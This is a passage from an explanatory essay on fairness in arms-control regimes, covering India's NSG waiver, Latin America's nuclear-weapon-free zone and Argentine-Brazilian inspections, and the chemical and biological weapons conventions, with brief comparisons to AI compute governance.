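Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance to the waiver. They wanted regular reviews of India's compliance, a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology, and an end to nuclear trade if it tested another nuclear weapon. India accepted only the reviews, according to *US Arm Twisting Wins India a Nuclear Waiver*. A meeting in August 2008 failed to reach consensus, and a second in September ran into an unplanned third day.

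Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, lobbied governments by phone, and India's foreign minister publicly repeated the promise not to test. According to Pacific Forum (2019), Bush reportedly spoke to China's president, Hu Jintao, and the Chinese delegation stayed away on the last day. The group adopted the waiver on 6 September. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* quotes a diplomat who described "complete silence" in the room and said many members had felt under American pressure.

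New Zealand declared that the waiver would become "null and void" if India tested again, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. But the waiver's text provides only for a meeting if a member thinks circumstances require one. The group decides by consensus, which had made the waiver hard to obtain. The Arms Control Association notes that a single member could also block any decision to stop the trade.

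### How it looked to states that had given up the bomb

India kept its arsenal and now had access to much the same trade as South Africa, which had given up its bombs and opened its whole nuclear industry to inspectors. Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, argued that India's political promises fell short of the legal duties of treaty members. He also warned that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. Weiss made the same point about uranium and added that India alone decides which of its future facilities to open to inspectors.

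The waiver's defenders could answer that three decades of restrictions had not stopped India, which tested five more devices in 1998. The deal at least brought more of its reactors under inspection, eight of them by 2014 under India's plan. This is a reasonable case for trading with India, but it offers little to a state that had renounced weapons partly to qualify for the same trade. South Africa, one such state, was a member of the group and did not block the waiver. Still, the complaint has lasted, and in 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement called for a ban, "without exception or further delay", on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty whose facilities are not under safeguards. It did not name India, and the wording applies equally to Pakistan and Israel.

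The United States had enough influence to persuade the other 44 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India. It refused Pakistan a similar deal, and had a defensible reason. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, whereas India had mostly kept its technology to itself. Pakistan turned to China, which agreed to build it more reactors and argued that a deal made before China joined the group in 2004 already covered them. An alliance was not always enough, since Israel sought an exemption in 2007 and did not get one. But neither India nor Pakistan would have got its reactors without the support of a powerful supplier. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had endorsed the 1992 rule, yet the suppliers could set it aside without asking them. Governments that license AI chips can also tighten or relax their rules without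 the buyers' consent.

### India's application to join

India applied to join the group in 2016. It could already buy reactors and fuel, but it wanted a say in the rules. It also wanted the legitimacy that membership would bring, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre. The members met in Seoul that June and took no decision on India, but agreed to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the treaty, as World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reported.

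China wants India to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while the United States says that India already qualifies. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary in The News International, lists Switzerland and Austria among the other states that held out in 2016. The group's criteria only partly support China, because they make treaty membership a factor for members to consider rather than a requirement. France was itself outside the treaty when it helped found the group. China's position also suits its interests, because India is its rival and Pakistan has applied too.

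India has had more success joining the three export control groups in which China is not a member and so has no vote. It joined the missile regime a few days after the Seoul meeting. By early 2018 it had also joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Australia Group, which covers goods that could be used to make chemical or biological weapons.

India was still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in mid-2026. Its new nuclear energy law makes it easier for foreign companies to enter the market but is unlikely to change that, according to The EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* (2026). In June 2026 Slovakia, a member, reaffirmed only a "constructive approach" to India's bid (The Tribune, *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*). If India were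 admitted under the present consensus rule, it could block Pakistan's entry and any decision to end nuclear trade with India after another Indian nuclear test.

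## Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone and the Argentine-Brazilian inspectors

By the time Argentina and Brazil won their exception to the suppliers' 2011 rule, they had been inspecting each other's nuclear plants for almost twenty years. Like India, both had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they thought it discriminatory. But the two countries, which had Latin America's most advanced nuclear programmes, also stayed outside the Treaty of Tlatelolco until 1994. Latin American governments had signed this regional ban on nuclear weapons in 1967, and it gave no member a privileged status, so unequal terms can't be the whole explanation for Argentina and Brazil's reluctance.

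### A ban written by states without the bomb

Brazil first suggested a Latin American zone free of nuclear weapons in September 1962, less than a month before the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. The missile crisis made the idea more urgent, and in April 1963 the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico announced that they would seek a treaty. A commission of Latin American states drafted it in Mexico City between 1965 and 1967. The nuclear powers had no vote on the treaty but influenced its text. *Common Security in Latin America* (Serrano, 1992) quotes a report from the American embassy in Mexico that "a significant number of our points are reflected in the treaty".

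Article 1 of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) requires every party to use its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and to keep nuclear weapons off its territory, whoever owns them. The ban on hosting weapons goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let West Germany host American bombs. The Latin American treaty also set up an agency, now known as OPANAL, in which each member has one vote. The members elect a council of five, and those elected normally cannot serve two terms in a row. Each party had to accept IAEA safeguards. A party that suspected another of cheating could also demand a special inspection, which the council had to arrange at once and the accuser usually had to pay for.

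Equality was easier to agree on in Latin America than in Geneva because none of the negotiating states had nuclear weapons. But a ban among Latin American states could not stop an outside power from bringing nuclear weapons into the region or using them there, so the drafters added two protocols for outside countries. Under Protocol I, countries with territories in the region (Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States) agree to apply the ban there. Under Protocol II, the nuclear powers agree to respect the zone, not to help anyone break its rules, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties.

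Non-nuclear states also sought a promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that nuclear weapons would not be used against them, but did not get it. In Latin America all five recognised nuclear powers made that promise: Britain in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974 and the Soviet Union in 1979. France and China did so eighteen years before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promise required little of the five powers, because the region mattered little to their defence and the protocol did not require them to give up any weapons.

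Nuclear powers have been slower to join the protocols for later zones. The United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties* shows that by December 2020 the United States had not ratified any of the equivalent protocols for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. None of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had signed the one for Southeast Asia, whose treaty covers wide stretches of sea and would restrict firing nuclear weapons from inside the zone.

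### Joining at different speeds

The drafters disagreed about when the treaty should start to bind anyone. Brazil wanted the outsiders' promises first, as a condition of any obligation. Mexico thought those promises "extremely advisable" but did not want to wait for them. Article 28 accommodated both by setting four conditions for entry into force:

1. Every eligible state in the region ratifies the treaty.
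2. Every outside state with territory in the zone ratifies Protocol I.
3. Every nuclear power ratifies Protocol II.
4. The parties conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

Any state could waive some or all of these conditions and be bound by the treaty without waiting for the rest. Eleven states had done so by April 1969, which was enough to set up OPANAL, and by 1975 the treaty was in force for 17. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, both without the waiver, so neither was bound. Argentina signed but did not ratify. Cuba refused to sign while the United States held its base at Guantánamo, and became the last state to ratify, in 2002. According to NTI, an American non-profit that tracks nuclear treaties, all 33 states in the region are now parties.

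The waiver kept the most reluctant government from holding up the others. It also let Brazil claim credit for ratifying while keeping its freedom of action. Musto (2015) finds in *Tlatelolco Tested*, a study based on OPANAL's archive, that Brazil used its partial membership to deflect criticism of its refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Still, requiring every condition to be met first would have delayed the ban for 35 years.

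The drafters also left a disagreement about peaceful nuclear explosions unresolved in the text. Article 18 permits such explosions, even with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons", provided they are consistent with the rest of the treaty. Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that releases nuclear energy in an uncontrolled way and has characteristics suited to war. García Robles, the Mexican diplomat who led the negotiations, held that any existing nuclear explosive would meet that definition, so Article 18 did not yet allow any explosions. Brazil wanted to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and build dams. Argentina's delegate argued that a device was a weapon only if its owner intended it as one.

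The United States thought the two technologies were indistinguishable and said so when it ratified Protocol II. But American officials accepted the wording as a "graceful way out" because they doubted that Argentina and Brazil would accept a treaty without it. Both countries kept their own interpretation of it for more than twenty years.

### What the nuclear powers held back

Neither the treaty nor Protocol II allows reservations, so the nuclear powers attached "understandings" and "declarations" instead. The United States declared that it would consider any party that attacked with a nuclear power's help to be in breach of that party's own obligations. This leaves room to argue that the promise not to use nuclear weapons against that party would then lapse. In *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), OPANAL objects that the French and Russian declarations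 contain reservations about the area the zone covers. It also disputes the British and American declarations, and had by then opened talks with three of the four states. In February 2026 its members were still asking all four to revise or withdraw their declarations, according to OPANAL (2026).

The treaty also does not address ships that carry nuclear weapons through the region. Argentina wanted to ban their passage, but the United States insisted on free transit, including through the Panama Canal, and the drafters' technical adviser doubted that anyone could police submarines. The drafters let each state decide whether to allow such ships through its territory.

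The Falklands War of 1982 showed the consequences of these gaps. A British nuclear-powered submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, and Argentina also accused Britain of bringing nuclear weapons into the zone. Britain would not say where its nuclear weapons were. It argued that the fighting lay outside the zone, since Argentina had never ratified the treaty, and that a nuclear-powered submarine was not a nuclear weapon. Its observer told OPANAL's conference in 1983 that "at least the United Kingdom has obligations". The conference, which had no means of finding out who was right, took note of Britain's denial and, "with concern", of Argentina's allegations.

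Britain had sent nuclear weapons south. The Buenos Aires Times summarises a later report by the website Declassified UK that three ships carried 31 nuclear depth charges towards the islands, though none entered the exclusion zone Britain had declared around them. In a press report carried in *British Use of Nuclear Weapons*, on the campaign site Belgrano Inquiry, a defence ministry spokesman said crews had moved the weapons between ships partly "to meet our obligations under the Treaty of Tlatelolco". If that is true, the promise affected British conduct even in wartime, but Latin American governments had only Britain's word for it, given years afterwards. Brazil complained in 1987 that there was no procedure for checking that the nuclear powers kept their side of the arrangement. The zone's members had equal rules, but the zone had the same imbalance as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because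 inspectors checked only the states without nuclear weapons.

### Two programmes under suspicion

Argentina opened Latin America's first nuclear power plant in 1974. A year later Brazil agreed to buy a complete nuclear industry from West Germany, including the means to enrich uranium and extract plutonium. Both countries had military governments for most of the following decade, and both worked on enrichment outside international safeguards. They were also quarrelling over dams on the Paraná river. American intelligence analysts saw a nuclear rivalry and expected that if one country built a bomb, the other would too.

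In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, Spektor (2015) used newly released documents and interviews to show that cooperation started earlier than this picture suggests. The generals settled the river dispute in 1979 and began exchanging nuclear information and materials in 1980. Both governments had a grievance against the United States, because President Carter had pressed West Germany to withhold the most sensitive technology from Brazil, and Argentina was fighting American demands for inspection of its whole programme. Both also resented the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tried to get seats in it. Officials in both countries hoped that if they reassured each other, outsiders would have less reason to press them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

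In 1983 Argentina told Brazil, before telling the public, that it could enrich uranium. Brazil gave Argentina the same advance notice about its own enrichment in 1987. By then both countries had civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina and José Sarney in Brazil. In July 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney round the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had never opened to the public. Sarney invited Alfonsín to a secret Brazilian installation in São Paulo state in April 1988, and visited another Argentine site that November.

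The visits did not end all secrecy. In 1986 the press had revealed deep shafts at a Brazilian air force base at Cachimbo, apparently meant for a nuclear test, and the Brazilian government denied their purpose until 1990. Argentine officials already knew about the site and chose not to let it stop the talks. Spektor thinks they could overlook it because they understood that Brazil's secret programme consisted of small laboratories run by rival armed services and was a long way from a bomb.

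### How the neighbours inspect each other

The two governments turned these courtesies into signed agreements in little more than a year. Nuclear Engineering International gives the sequence. In November 1990 they announced a common accounting system for nuclear material and the start of reciprocal inspections. In July 1991 they signed an agreement at Guadalajara that renounced all nuclear explosives, including those for peaceful use, and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement to put all nuclear material in both countries under safeguards. It took effect in March 1994 and committed Argentina and Brazil to essentially the same inspections as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which neither had joined when they signed.

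ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Each facility's operator reports the facility's design, its stock of nuclear material and every change in that stock to the national authorities, who pass the reports to ABACC. The inspectors check that the facility matches its declared design, then audit its material by much the same methods as the IAEA. Some inspections take place at short notice or with none. ABACC's staff then judge whether the declarations were complete and correct, and a serious discrepancy can lead to a special inspection.

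IAEA inspectors usually work alongside the Argentine-Brazilian inspectors. The two agencies share some equipment and coordinate their visits, but each must reach its own conclusion. This guards against the risk that two neighbouring governments that both dislike outside pressure might agree to overlook each other's violations. Inspection by neighbours also has advantages, since each country has more to fear from the other's cheating than a distant agency does, and each sees exactly what it asks the other to show.

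ABACC reports 119 inspections in 2025, with 98 inspectors and 75 facilities under safeguards. In November 2026 it hosted the 24th meeting of the committee that the four parties use to manage their agreement.

### Yes to the treaty, no to the Additional Protocol

Argentina, Brazil and Chile still objected to parts of the Tlatelolco treaty. In particular, they feared that letting one member demand an inspection of another would cause conflicts. They proposed amendments, and in 1992 the parties agreed that only the IAEA could carry out special inspections. All three countries became full members in 1994.

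| | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Return to civilian government | 1983 | 1985 |
| Agreement creating ABACC | 1991 | 1991 |
| Full membership of Tlatelolco | 1994 | 1994 |
| Entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1994 | 1996 |
| Entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1995 | 1998 |

By then, joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty required little more of Argentina and Brazil, since both had already renounced nuclear explosives and opened all their nuclear material to inspection. President Carlos Menem of Argentina wanted close relations with the United States and foreign investment, and staying out of the treaty hindered both. Brazil held out for three more years, until almost the only other countries outside the treaty were India, Pakistan, Israel and Cuba. Its Congress approved accession on the understanding that the nuclear powers would take effective steps towards eliminating their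 weapons. Before joining the treaty, both countries had also entered the suppliers' club that had once restricted them, so for them, at least, the division between sellers and buyers was not permanent.

Brazil has not accepted the Additional Protocol, the voluntary agreement that lets IAEA inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activity. Its 2008 national defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil has few other ways to press them, because the non-nuclear parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up their power over its renewal in 1995.

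Brazil also has more practical reasons to resist wider inspection. It regards the design of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich its uranium, as a commercial secret. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, and the IAEA settled for a partial view. The Brazilian navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which the four-party agreement permits under special procedures, and wider inspection could expose the technology.

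Brazilian officials add that ABACC already provides a second set of inspectors. This argument is weaker, because ABACC mainly verifies what the two governments declare, while the protocol is meant to reveal what a government has not declared. But Brazil breaks no obligation by refusing the protocol, and the exception in the suppliers' 2011 rule means it loses little trade.

### Were equal terms the reason?

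The 1967 treaty creating Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone offered countries in the region equal terms, but Argentina and Brazil did not agree to be bound by it until 1994. Soon afterward, both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose terms were still unequal. This suggests that equal terms were not enough to persuade them to join a treaty, and that they would accept unequal terms once they had other reasons to join.

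The return to democracy fits the timing better, but only partly. Cooperation began under the generals, Alfonsín did not ratify the Tlatelolco treaty, and both governments still opposed joining any international non-proliferation treaty in 1989. Civilian rule probably mattered most for the visits, which Alfonsín and Sarney used to assert control over programmes that their armed forces had run in secret.

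The decisive agreements came after Menem took office in 1989 and Fernando Collor in 1990, both amid hyperinflation. Both presidents had promised to control prices and wanted to open their economies to foreign capital. Finance ministries in both countries had come to believe that the nuclear programmes were expensive and discouraged investors. Economic pressure therefore explains the timing better than anything else, but not why the two governments chose to inspect each other, since signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have satisfied investors just as well.

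Neither Argentina nor Brazil needed a bomb. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), a meeting of people who had taken part in the events, concluded that the two countries' political rivalry had never become a nuclear one. Participants may remember the past as calmer than it was, and Brazilian documents are scarce. Musto cites evidence that after Argentina's enrichment announcement in 1983, Brazil thought Argentina could have a nuclear explosive within a few years. Yet Brazil did not respond with a crash programme, and it had secretly helped Argentina during the Falklands War. India, by contrast, had fought a war with China, which then tested a bomb, so an agency like ABACC between them would have had to begin with China already armed.

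Equal terms seem to have mattered most for the form of the agreement. For two decades, both governments had told their publics that full international inspection was a tool of the nuclear powers. They could accept it without retracting that claim because each was also inspected by a neighbour that submitted to the same checks. They agreed to IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material more than three years before Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and more than six years before Brazil did.

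## The Chemical Weapons Convention: one ban for every state

Argentina and Brazil accepted the same inspections as each other, but the nuclear powers had no part in that arrangement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, put the United States and Russia under the same ban and inspections as every other member. Those two countries held more than 90% of the chemical weapons that members later declared, and both have since destroyed their declared stockpiles.

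The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war but let states make and store it. Many states reserved the right to use it if an enemy used it first. The 1993 convention, which took effect in April 1997, forbids its members to develop, make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks compliance. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW's founders modelled it on the IAEA.

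### A heavier burden for possessors

A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. OPCW's *Article IV*, which covers existing stocks, then requires it to show inspectors every weapon and move none except to a destruction plant. It submits a plan before each year's destruction and a report afterwards. The original members had ten years, until April 2007, to finish. They had to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five and 45 per cent within seven. An annex on the *Order of destruction* allowed extensions but capped the total at fifteen years, ending in April 2012.

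A state that possesses chemical weapons pays for their destruction and for the inspectors who watch it, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise. A state must also clear up chemical weapons it abandoned in other countries. Japan is still recovering munitions its army left in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, inspectors had verified the destruction of 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

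| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to make, hold or use chemical weapons | All parties | From entry into force | OPCW |
| To declare weapons and relevant industry | All parties | 30 days | OPCW |
| To destroy existing stocks | Parties that have any | Ten years, or fifteen at most | OPCW, on site |
| To admit inspectors to civilian plants | Parties with plants above set sizes | Continuous | OPCW |
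| To avoid hampering peaceful trade | All parties | None | No designated body |

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a deadline for disarmament and has inspectors verify it. But its promise about trade in chemicals is as vague as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise about sharing peaceful nuclear technology.

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 28,000. Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Syria and a country that the OPCW does not name, widely known to be South Korea, declared the rest.

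The two largest possessors, the United States and Russia, missed both deadlines. By April 2012 the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stock and Russia a little over 60 per cent. People living near the American depots in Kentucky and Colorado had opposed burning the weapons, and Congress made the army find another method. Russia struggled to pay, so the United States, Germany and others covered part of its costs, which softened the rule that possessors pay. In December 2011 the members voted by 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the late possessors continue destroying their weapons under closer reporting.

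Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023, bringing the verified total destroyed to 72,304 tonnes, according to OPCW (2023). The United States finished eleven years late, which is a serious breach of the deadline. But inspectors could say at any point how much was left, so the other members had some basis for deciding whether a possessor was slow or stalling.

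### Schedules, inspectors and the Executive Council

The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts if someone means to kill or harm people with it, whether or not it appears on a list. The lists, called schedules, determine how closely inspectors watch civilian industry:

- Schedule 1 contains substances with hardly any use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in all, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks.
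- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with modest commercial uses. One is thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and is a single step away from mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

Inspectors also visit plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, 130 of them at such plants.

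This work falls mainly on countries with large chemical industries, and possessors get no exemption like the one in nuclear safeguards. But the chemical rules are less equal in practice than on paper. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis, although the convention gives no member either right.

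Routine inspectors see only what a state has declared. But a member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours of the request. The accused state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though it may shield secrets unrelated to the accusation.

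No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States and others have accused several members of cheating. An accuser would have to reveal some of what it knows, and an inspection that found nothing would help the accused. A request might also provoke a demand for an inspection in return. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating even though nobody has used it, but there is no way to measure how much. The first request probably becomes harder to make with each year that passes without one.

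All the parties elect the Executive Council's 41 members for two-year terms. Each region has a quota, and within the quotas 16 seats normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries. Technical capability also earns countries seats on the IAEA's Board. But no country has a permanent seat or a veto on the Executive Council, and important decisions need a two-thirds majority of its members. Russia, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, again failed to win election to the Executive Council in November 2025, while Ukraine won a seat with 99 votes, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025).

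### Article XI and the Australia Group

Developing countries wanted the convention to protect their access to chemicals and equipment. Article XI commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of both for peaceful purposes. It also forbids them to keep trade restrictions among themselves, including those in other international agreements, that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" in the convention.

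Those words were aimed at the Australia Group, which Australia brought together in 1985. Iraq was then using chemical weapons against Iran and had bought many of the ingredients from ordinary Western firms. The group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union, and it works much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its lists include biological agents, as well as equipment that the convention's schedules do not cover, such as corrosion-resistant reaction vessels. A buyer in a country that has joined the convention still needs a licence.

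Iran, among the most persistent critics, argues that a party has already renounced chemical weapons and opened its industry to inspectors, so a closed group of exporters should not judge it a second time. Cuba, Pakistan and, in earlier years, India have argued the same. They can also point out that in August 1992, as the negotiations were ending, Australia told the other delegations on the group's behalf that its members would review their controls with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied. The controls remain more than thirty years later. When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the president to certify that nothing in the treaty would weaken the group.

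The group's members answer that the convention also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons "in any way", and that they can't keep that promise without checking what their firms sell. They read Article XI as forbidding only restrictions that are incompatible with the convention, and they consider a licence that stops only suspicious sales compatible. They also say they refuse very few applications. Syria is the best evidence for their side, because it showed that a government could join the convention, declare a stockpile and still keep using chemical weapons.

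Article XI does not settle the matter because it does not specify which restrictions are incompatible with the convention. The exporters seem to have the better argument for keeping some controls, but the critics have the stronger case on procedure, because the Australia Group decides in private which countries fully comply, and a country it doubts has nowhere to appeal. India eventually got around this problem by joining the group in 2018.

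The convention also has its own trade rules, which encourage joining by making it expensive for a country with a chemical industry to stay out. Since 2000, parties have been forbidden to sell Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the convention. To sell those countries Schedule 3 chemicals, they need a certificate from the buyer's government.

Members also receive training, help for their laboratories and, under Article X, assistance if someone threatens or attacks them with chemical weapons. Much of this again depends on donations. A trust fund for Ukraine had received 8.2 million euros by March 2026 and spent 3.4 million of it.

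### Syria joined and went on using gas

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under American and Russian pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). That August, rockets filled with sarin had killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Within about a year, the OPCW had verified the destruction of the stockpile that President Bashar al-Assad's government declared. But government forces used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and chlorine killed people in Douma in 2018, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Inspectors could not have taken Syria's chlorine away, because the convention's schedules omit the chemical, which cities need to treat water.

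The OPCW's staff had doubted Syria's declaration from the start. They listed 26 unresolved issues, of which only seven had been closed by March 2026. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into who was responsible for the attacks. The convention's members then voted in 2018, by 82 to 24, to let the OPCW's own staff name the perpetrators in Syria. No member has a veto under the convention, so the majority could act when the Security Council could not. Russia has disputed the results ever since, and its delegate told the Council in June 2026 that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself" (UN News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

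In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Russia, China and Iran voted against the suspension. No member had received this penalty before, and it had little practical effect.

Inspectors gained access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government arranged 32 visits for them and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 the inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Syria regained its vote by consensus in July (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the hidden aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

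Syria's chemical disarmament is still unfinished. In January 2026 inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious gas cylinders, but Syrian officials said the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that its declaration will ever be completely accurate. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that Syria can't afford the clean-up, so the rule that possessors pay is of little use here, and that the United States has stopped funding efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

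For a decade, inspectors knew that Syria's declaration was wrong but could not make the government correct it. The fairness of the convention's terms seems to have mattered very little. Assad joined because he feared bombing, and he cheated because gas was useful against rebels and civilians who had no masks.

### Accusations against Russia

Britain accused Russia of using Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent, to try to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. Western governments made a similar accusation in 2020 over the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who survived but later died in a Russian prison. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden concluded from samples of Navalny's remains that he had been given epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Russia denies all of this. An assassin needs only a tiny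 quantity, so none of these cases shows that Russia hid a military stockpile, but they cast doubt on whether it declared its whole programme.

Some accounts of chemical weapons use in the war in Ukraine overstate the evidence. The OPCW confirmed that several samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but that is banned as a method of warfare. The laboratory results don't show who released it, although the American think tank FDD (2025) describes such findings as confirming Russian use. Russia alleges that it found a Ukrainian cache of toxic munitions in 2025.

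The OPCW's staff may name the perpetrators of chemical attacks only in Syria, unless the members extend their mandate. They also can't open an investigation on their own initiative, as the director-general reminded members who were worried about reports of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war.

### Egypt's reason for staying out

Four countries were outside the convention when the last declared stocks were destroyed in 2023. Israel had signed it but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed. Egypt, which used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s, does not object to the convention's terms but says it will not join until Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several Arab governments took this position in 1993, arguing that they should not give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear weapons.

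So Egypt stayed out of a treaty that applies the same rules to every state because of an inequality outside it, Israel's nuclear position. Nearly every other Arab state joined within about fifteen years, although that position had not changed. Either they cared less about the principle than Egypt did, or the benefits of joining outweighed it.

### The biological ban had equal terms and no inspectors

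The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gave possessors nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use, with no inspectors to check that they had. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union, one of three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, set up a new secret programme within about two years of signing, behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

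Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to worries about companies' proprietary information. American officials also doubted that inspectors could detect cheating, because a small laboratory can grow dangerous germs and destroy them quickly. The Soviet Union had violated the ban on biological weapons even though it applied equally to all its members. Without inspectors, other governments could suspect the violation for years but not prove it.

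### Did the ban depend on weapons nobody needed?

One skeptical explanation for the chemical convention is that the great powers gave up weapons they could do without. Masks and suits protect trained troops, the wind can blow gas back on the attacker, and a state with nuclear weapons has a stronger deterrent. An editorial from the American government broadcaster VOA called the destroyed US stockpile "obsolete", and in 1985, eight years before the convention, Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of it.

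The history of the negotiations mostly supports this explanation. In 1987 the United States was still making new chemical weapons to replace old ones. Two years later President George H. W. Bush proposed to keep 2 per cent of the American stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty. Other governments objected that this would create two classes of member. Bush dropped the idea in May 1991, soon after American forces had defeated a chemically armed Iraq without using chemical weapons themselves. The United States had therefore sought an exception for itself in the chemical treaty too, and gave it up once the weapons looked dispensable.

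India had refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, but it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention at the start, declared about 1,000 tonnes of weapons that it had previously denied having, and destroyed them by 2009. This is weaker evidence than it looks that equal terms win over a state that objects to unequal ones, because India had not been relying on gas to deter China or Pakistan. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons also offered equal terms, but India and the other eight nuclear-armed states did not join. Likewise, the United States, Russia and China wanted to keep their landmines and never joined the ban on them.

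The value of a weapon can change, and governments disagree about it. Revulsion after the First World War and the 1925 Geneva Protocol discouraged many armies from building their plans around gas, which is one reason they could later give it up. The United States thought it could do without germ weapons just as the Soviet Union was expanding its programme, and Assad kept using gas after the great powers had abandoned it. An equal ban seems to need possessors that can live without the weapon, and inspectors to catch those that only pretend they can, though there are too few cases to be sure.

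*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as one model for stopping the largest AI training runs everywhere. The leading AI powers do not regard their best models as obsolete, so the easiest part of the convention to copy may be its definition of chemical weapons by purpose, which leaves the chemical industry in place. Governments could likewise ban a particular use of AI everywhere if none of them much wants it, though that would leave the gap in general capability between countries as wide as before.

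## Does a sense of unfairness weaken a regime?

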